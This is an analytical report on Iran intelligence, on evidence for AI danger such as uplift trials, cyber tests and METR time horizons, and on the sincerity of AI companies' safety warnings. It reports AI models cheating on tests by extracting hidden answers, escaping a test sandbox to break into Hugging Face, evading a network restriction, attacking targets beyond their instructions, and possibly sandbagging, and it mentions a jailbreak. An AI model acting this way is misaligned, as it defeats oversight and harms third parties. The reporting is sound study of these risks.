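Overriding intelligence means acting against an assessment that was received intact, whereas politicisation distorts the assessment or its presentation. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (2026) argues that Trump overrode the intelligence on Iran and that calling the war an intelligence failure shields him. In its account, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu brought a plan for quick success to Washington in February. Ratcliffe reportedly called the prospect of regime change "farcical", Rubio dismissed it with a profanity and Caine set out the military risks,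 but Trump went ahead.

Several of the agencies' warnings have held up well. They had long expected Iran to use the Strait of Hormuz as leverage, and it disrupted shipping there. Before the war, Gabbard delivered an assessment that killing Khamenei could bring a more extreme government to power and speed up the pursuit of a bomb, according to Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026). She later confirmed that his son and successor, Mojtaba, was more hardline. Nobody has shown that the pursuit of a bomb has sped up. Still, this is a much better record than the agencies had on Iraq in 2002.

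But most of these warnings were about whether a war would work, and an adviser could think regime change was farcical and still want to bomb Iran's missiles. The reports of what advisers said in private also come from leaks, and officials benefit from being remembered as doubters of an unpopular war. The DIA's estimates and Gabbard's written testimony are stronger evidence that Trump's claims about the danger went beyond the intelligence.

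A president can honestly override intelligence, either because he distrusts his agencies, with Iraq as a good reason, or because he accepts their estimate but decides that even a small chance of an Iranian bomb is too much. Trump could have told the public that the agencies saw no rebuilding of enrichment but that he would not take the risk. Instead he said that Iran had tried to rebuild its programme, without mentioning their view. Gabbard left the same finding out of her spoken testimony, which distorted the presentation of the intelligence but not the analysis itself. The argument that leaders merely overrode sound analysis is therefore right about the decision to go to war, but too generous about how they explained it to the public.

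Official claims of success have also gone further than the intelligence supports. Trump said that the war had largely destroyed Iran's military capabilities, but American agencies estimate that Iran still has 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran retains an estimated 1,500-2,500 missiles, WSJ reports*. The agencies have low confidence in that figure, partly because they can't tell how many missiles are in storage.

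More recent reporting raises doubts about the analysis itself. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* (2026) quotes officials who say that the CIA has stopped writing joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views, and that some analysts avoid contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation. The officials did not say which subjects were affected, and the CIA said it participates fully in the council's work. UA.News' *US intelligence sharing on Iran slows down* (2026) reports that, according to five current and former officials, none of the council's assessments had been devoted to the Iran war, though the intelligence director's office said the council's output was close to normal.

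If analysts did feel such pressure before the war, it would have pushed them towards finding that Iran was rebuilding, so their finding that Iran was not is more credible.

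## What evidence would show that an AI model is dangerous?

Researchers have to infer what an AI model can do from its behaviour, whereas UN inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium. They use knowledge tests, tasks the model carries out by itself, simulated attacks, trials with human participants and reports of real incidents. Each kind of evidence comes closer to actual harm than the one before, but is usually slower or harder to obtain, so people rely heavily on test scores in public debate.

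### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent.

A low score on a test like this was once good evidence that a model was safe, because a model with less knowledge than a virologist could hardly replace one. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because anyone trying to make a virus also has to obtain materials, keep cells alive and notice when the model is wrong. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, a co-author of a large laboratory trial explained that models now outscore experts on most biology tests, so developers can no longer use those tests to rule out the danger.

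A model's score on its own also doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices either AI models or only the internet and tested them on eight groups of computer-based biology problems. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took.

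The result is less alarming than it sounds because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. The human baseline, the performance researchers compare a model with, was therefore that of an expert working quickly and alone. Only ten novices took the written tests.

### Agent tasks and simulated attacks

In an agent task, a model works through a long job by itself, such as writing and debugging a program. METR summarizes a model's results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the American developer OpenAI. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

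| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. The judgement may well be right, but OpenAI had an interest in the result and supplied part of the evidence.

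An employer who wants a week's programming done should count cheating as failure, since a model that cheats hasn't shown it can do 270 hours of honest work. Someone worried about break-ins should look closely at the cheating itself, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is close to what a hacker does.

Simulated attacks test whether a model, or a person using one, can complete a whole chain of steps. Cyberattacks happen on computers, so a simulation on a closed network can be fairly realistic, although it may lack alert defenders. A simulated weapons attack, by contrast, has to stop at a written plan.

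*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large exercise of this kind led by Amazon. The researchers asked 527 people without expert training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model, and some planned without the model and then revised their work with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had AI help.

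The experts also rated the instructions in the AI-assisted plans. The researchers had set a warning threshold of 10 per cent being of expert quality, and every weapon type passed it, from 19 per cent for biological plans to 69 per cent for chemical ones. But the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. To confirm uplift, they required plans made with the model to be significantly better on the same measure, by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people started from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan.

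The expert-quality rating falsely signalled uplift for all three weapon types where the study did not confirm it. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flagged, was therefore 100 per cent. However, that rate is based on only three cases from one model, and the rule for confirming uplift was so strict that it could have missed a real effect. The researchers also applied this rating only to plans made with AI, so we can't tell how many search-engine plans would have been rated expert-quality.

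Luck causes false alarms too. A study that makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this. Amazon, which had a stake in the result, reports that it added safeguards and that the model then passed a retest.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The study randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the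 latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, so it is good evidence against an enormous effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

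After seeing these results, the researchers built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. With it, they estimated that AI would make success on a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). An analysis that researchers choose after seeing the data deserves less weight than one they committed to beforehand, but other evidence also pointed towards some benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also did better at growing cells, but when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as a failure, that difference could have been due to chance.

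Experts had expected AI to help more than it did in the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts from this companion study of 27 per cent success with AI and 12 per cent without. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after the trial.

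Better advice from newer models might help novices if the participants failed because the advice was bad, but it might not help much if they lacked the hand skills. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the transcripts and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having ordered the right pieces. But many had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those, and only 29 had a combination and method that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of the 56.

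Bad advice was therefore a larger obstacle than it had seemed. The same reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Neither piece replaces another trial, and both come from SecureBio, a non-profit that has some stake in the danger being taken seriously because it developed the virology test and assesses models before release.

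By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial using 2026 models. The Amazon exercise used a newer model but produced only plans. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models, "rather than a distinct step change", but it relied on benchmarks.

Trials are slow. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the 2025 trial, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Money is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions. Experts are also harder to recruit than novices, though they may be the people a model helps most. In August 2026, researchers used specialised AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 and obtained 16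 that worked, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. We can learn little from a trial with undergraduates about what a laboratory like that could do.

### Real incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had got out of their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The models used a previously unknown vulnerability and took information that helped them cheat on the test. An incident like this shows that AI models can break into real computer systems in practice.

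It is harder to say how often this would happen, or whether a public version with its safeguards on would do the same. If a criminal had used the models, we would also want to know whether he could have managed without them.

A lack of attacks is only weak reassurance if attacks were already rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no real AI-enabled biological attack has happened. But if such attacks would normally occur once in 20 years and AI had doubled the rate, the chance of two years without an attack would still be 82 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if AI had made no difference.

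### What the model adds

Imagine a new model that scores 90 per cent on a virology exam on which experts average 40 per cent. Out of 1,000 beginners who try a dangerous procedure, 10 would succeed with a search engine, 30 with the AI models already on the market, and 32 with the new one. The new model's marginal risk is therefore two extra successes per 1,000 attempts, and withdrawing it would prevent only those two. Critics could truthfully say that it more than triples the success rate of people who have only a search engine, but that comparison leaves out the models people can already use.

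The result therefore depends largely on what AI is compared with. Hong's trial and Amazon's exercise both compared it with the internet alone. In its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023.

An old baseline makes a new model look more dangerous, but it also captures increases that build up over several models. If ten successive models each raised the success rate by 10 per cent, none would look dangerous next to its predecessor, yet together they would multiply the rate by about 2.6. A fixed baseline is therefore right for estimating how much danger AI has added in total, while a decision about whether to ban one model should use its marginal risk.

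Whether a capability is dangerous also depends on who uses the model. CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Good advice on enriching uranium doesn't help someone who has no uranium, but it might help a government that already has scientists and centrifuges.

### Tests that miss a danger

Elicitation means trying to bring out everything a model can do. Without it, a model may fail a test because it lacked the right tools or refused to answer. To avoid this, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview search and research tools, rewrote prompts after failures and tested a version without the usual safeguards. For its automated tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from several versions. This is a reasonable way to estimate the most the model can do, but the score will overstate the abilities of the version that customers get.

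Ordinary users often get much less out of a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat the novices using them. In Hong's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, which might have helped them spot what was going wrong. A determined attacker with months to practise could do better than these participants. But the trial gave them a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect in the real world.

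A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show "substantial situational awareness", which makes holding back possible but is not evidence that the model did so. METR took some comfort from the model's visible cheating because it meant OpenAI's monitoring could catch misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

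The concern is legitimate, but it resembles the reasoning of analysts who treated Iraq's denials as signs of concealment. Anyone who distrusts good behaviour should be able to name some evidence that would be reassuring. METR says that to get it, outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal test before release doesn't provide.

### One result, two headlines

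A writer can make most of these studies sound frightening or comforting without misquoting a number.

| Study | Alarming version | Reassuring version |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. | Fewer people finished the core tasks with AI than without it. |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI made novices four times as accurate. | Novices with AI still got most answers wrong. |
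| Gupta and colleagues | The model gave expert-quality help with all four weapon types. | The study confirmed material uplift for only one of them. |
| METR | The time horizon is over 270 hours. | The time horizon is about 11 hours. |

Multipliers are especially easy to misuse. A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, objects that the fourfold gain in Zhang's study was a rise in accuracy from 5 per cent to 17 per cent. An honest report should give both the multiplier and the underlying rates, because a small chance of success can matter a great deal when thousands of people might try.

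Readers can also mistake odds for probabilities. CSIS reports a UK AISI study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. How much more likely they were to succeed depends on the success rate without AI, though many readers will take the figure to mean 4.7 times as likely. If half the people without AI had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 82 per cent with AI, which is only 1.6 times the rate. If 2 per cent had succeeded, it would mean about 9 per cent, which is more than four times the rate.

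### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Large AI developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, but they often add safeguards before they know whether a model has reached it. Hindustan Times reported that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

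The companies word these decisions carefully. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it is "treating" its models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos Preview that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower threshold, but applied strong safeguards anyway. It judged that a later model, Mythos 5, had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before.

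None of these statements is a finding that the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a 5 per cent chance of serious danger. If its estimates are accurate, 19 out of 20 models that just reach that threshold will not be seriously dangerous. The policy may still be wise, especially since safeguards take months to build. But a government that wants to restrict such a model can quote the developer's label as though tests had shown the model to be dangerous, when it probably isn't.

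A developer may also become unable to rule out a danger because its tests are now too easy. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests, which left the company with less certain methods such as user reports. When MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's judgement about the later Mythos 5.1, it encouraged the company to develop new tests for the higher threshold and run more human trials.

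Precaution can reduce the evidence available. Anthropic says that when its safeguards keep the risk low, it may publish less analysis of whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the answer no longer affects its decision much. That makes sense for a company deciding how to release a model, but it leaves a government with less evidence when deciding whether to ban it.

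## Are AI companies sincere when they warn about their own models?

AI companies have warned about their own models for years and have kept attracting customers and investors, whereas a drug company that warned that its new pill might kill people would expect to sell less of it. Some critics conclude that the warnings are a kind of advertising, since a model that can break into a bank's computers must also be good at programming. Others think the companies want rules that would hold back their competitors.

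### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. It published only a small version at first, because it worried that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Nine months without much misuse of GPT-2 is weak evidence about how dangerous it was, because the public did not have the full model for most of that time, although people now often cite it as a false alarm and it was certainly feeble by later standards. The episode is also weak evidence that OpenAI was sincere. The company had no product based on GPT-2 to sell, so it gave up little by holding the model back, and it got a great deal of press.

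Dario Amodei led the research team behind GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, becoming its chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, years before he had a financial stake in Anthropic. People are more likely to hold a belief sincerely if they held it before they could profit from it, though they may examine it less carefully once they can.

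OpenAI's 2023 report on its tests of GPT-4 contains a clearer case of threat inflation. It describes the model persuading a human worker to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and human interventions that had helped the model. Readers would therefore have thought the model was more independent than it was. Quanta Magazine suggests that companies publish such stories because they are superb advertising. That may be right, but researchers who want the public to take a risk seriously would also be tempted to leave out dull details.

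### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In a statement quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it said it had decided against a general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". The main worry was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

That month in BBC Future, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not given false-positive rates or comparisons with existing tools. Both are needed to judge how useful the model is. Suppose a model reports 1,000 flaws in a company's software, but 950 are imaginary and an older scanning program had already found 40 of the other 50. The model has then found ten new flaws, and engineers have had to check 1,000 reports to get them.

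False alarms matter less when a model also exploits the flaws it finds, because a successful attack proves that the flaw was real. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of such attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

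Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

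These results answer only part of Khlaaf's objection. The institute compared Mythos Preview with earlier AI models but not with older security tools, and it reported the model's successes but not its false alarms. Still, Anthropic's claim of a large increase in capability looks true. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute estimated in February 2026 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview substantially exceeded that trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did too, which suggests that withholding one company's model could not keep the capability scarce for long.

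The institute's tests of Mythos Preview don't show why Anthropic held it back. Some critics suggested that Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to offer the model to everyone. If so, it would have had to limit access anyway and could have presented this as caution. Anthropic may also have both feared misuse and lacked computing power. To know how much each reason mattered, outsiders would need to see how much spare capacity it had that spring and how it chose the customers who got access.

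According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That would be a large sacrifice, but the estimate is Amodei's own, and Anthropic gave up much less if it could not have served many more customers.

OpenAI made a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra, saying on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model would reach "Critical", the top level for cyber danger in its safety policy. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level, and the company began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The UK institute's tests again gave the claim some independent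 support. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was also advertising the skill it warned about, promoting Astra as the best model available for cybersecurity.

### The call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The reasons Amodei gave were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

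He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the kind of access employees have;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult;
- democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The New Indian Express reported in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

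The economist George Stigler's work offers a reason why AI companies might seek regulation even if they didn't believe their own warnings. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The result, which economists call regulatory capture, is rules that favour firms already in the market. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that slowed down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026).

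Some critics, including the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argue nearly the opposite, that warnings from AI executives help companies avoid regulation. Amodei has since asked Congress to let government agencies block unsafe models, which fits the charge of regulatory capture better than this one.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that start-ups could not afford to comply with Amodei's proposals. It also says that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, and that Open Philanthropy's co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. If that is right, METR's favourable findings about Anthropic deserve closer checking than its unfavourable ones.

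The charge that the plan would create a cartel is more plausible than the charge that it helps only Anthropic, since Anthropic's main rivals supported it. Suppose two AI companies each spend $50 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $30 billion, each saves $20 billion and keeps its customers. If only one cuts, it saves the same amount but loses customers worth $40 billion. A joint slowdown would therefore be profitable even if AI were perfectly safe. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

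But a company that sincerely feared AI would also want a joint slowdown, because if it slowed down alone, it would lose customers while its rivals kept building. A cynical company is therefore about as likely as a frightened one to call for everyone to slow down, so the call is little evidence of which kind Anthropic is.

Sacks proposed a test of sincerity in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for a law. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. This is partly right, because a company that slows down alone gives something up, which is better evidence of sincerity than asking for a law. But Sacks also wrote that slowing down would be "simply good business", because the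 companies could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers want reliable models. So on his account, slowing down wouldn't show that the companies were sincere, even though refusing would show that they weren't.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he objects that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks commercial pressure distorts good intentions, so the public should not let the AI industry design its own rules even if its leaders mean well.

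### What the critics stand to gain

Sacks is an interested source too. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes him as an AI investor as well as a White House adviser, and investors can lose money when regulation slows an industry. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that wealthy opponents of regulation had persuaded the president to back off the order that May. By then, Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into political groups that promote AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. Gizmodo also cites a figure of $910,000 for Anthropic's lobbying.

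*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) called the charge of fear-mongering "a convenient line" for people in the White House who want faster progress and for some of Anthropic's competitors. Albergotti, a technology editor with years of experience of corporate spin, thought Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere. That is only one journalist's impression, but he had less at stake than Sacks did.

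Tech Trenches noted, as another reason for suspicion, that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept coming close to product launches or fundraising. Its author, who uses the company's models and is unhappy with several of them, admitted that he couldn't prove anyone had planned this. Coincidence would explain much of it. If a company has ten launches and financial announcements in a year, at least 21 days apart, then 210 days of the year fall within ten days of one. A warning published on a random date would therefore have a 58 per cent chance of being that close.

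### Would they have done it anyway?

Few of the companies' actions are clear costly signals, because most would have made some sense without any belief in the danger.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, the company paused all other training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused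 its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses must have been expensive, but Sacks's argument about liability explains most of them well. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has to stop and investigate, even if its managers think talk of catastrophe is nonsense. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence of sincerity because OpenAI acted on its own tests, though it also had a commercial reason, since customers would not want an agent that ignored its limits. The pauses suggest that managers at both companies believed their models were misbehaving, but they are weaker evidence that the managers expected a disaster.

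Anthropic's actions in November are harder to explain away because, by its own account, it was not responding to an incident. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways of detecting misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for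 research to make later models more capable.

Part of this would make sense even if Anthropic did not fear AI. It wanted the extra weeks partly to protect its model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy, which are among its most valuable trade secrets. The 14-day wait has no such obvious commercial benefit, so it is better evidence that Anthropic believes its own warnings. But the wait is short, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. The wait also helps Amodei argue for a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

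Anthropic's shares rose about 9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to CNBC figures cited by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The rise doesn't show that the delay cost the company nothing. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in October.

| Action | What the company gave up | Why it might have done the same without believing in the danger |
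|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2 | Very little | Publicity |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Too little computing power, or fear of lawsuits |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause training | Weeks of some kinds of work | Liability after break-ins |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned launch | An unreliable agent would put off customers |
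| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | Protecting trade secrets |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models to improve later ones | Two weeks of help from each frontier model | Support for a law it wants |

Other actions suggest insincerity. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Someone who feared AI could defend the change by arguing that a careful company that pauses alone lets a careless one take the lead. A company that had never believed in the danger would also have been glad to drop the promise, so the change is only weak evidence of insincerity. It is much better evidence of how far to rely on Anthropic's later promises. A public commitment constrains a company only if breaking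 it does the company serious harm, and Anthropic still listed successfully on the stock market nine months later.

That listing and the industry's continued spending on larger models raise Sacks's simplest objection. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported that he told CBS News it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while believing that frontier AI would end humanity. But Amodei does not say that it will. In his second essay he argues that the risks depend on how companies build AI, that careful choices can make them very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks pausing would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. Someone who held these views would keep building and would need investors to fund the work, as would someone who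 cared only about money.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. A sincere belief that also justifies a very profitable business needs more support than that. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

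### Documents written for other readers

A company's statements to investors and legislators can be more informative than its statements to the public. Tech Trenches doubted that outsiders could confirm Anthropic's delay, since only the company had seen the original schedule. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it warned that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Because a false statement there could bring legal penalties, the blogger accepted that the company had postponed something.

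The other document is less flattering to Anthropic. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Politico reported on the bill in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

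Anthropic may have changed its mind, since one of its policy staff said soon after the leak that the company would revise the language on state laws. It may also have drafted a weak bill because it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger. But in the draft, Anthropic was asking legislators for less than its chief executive later asked for in public. Amodei's November essay included no bill text, so nobody can yet compare the speed limit he describes with the one Anthropic would lobby for.

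## Did the evidence justify the US suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its Mythos models. Anthropic had been warning for two months that the Mythos models were unusually good at hacking. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do everything this jailbreak exposed. Hardly anyone outside the government and the companies has been able to check.

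### From release to return

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and officials hadn't objected.

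Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the jailbreak within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on an unrelated call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

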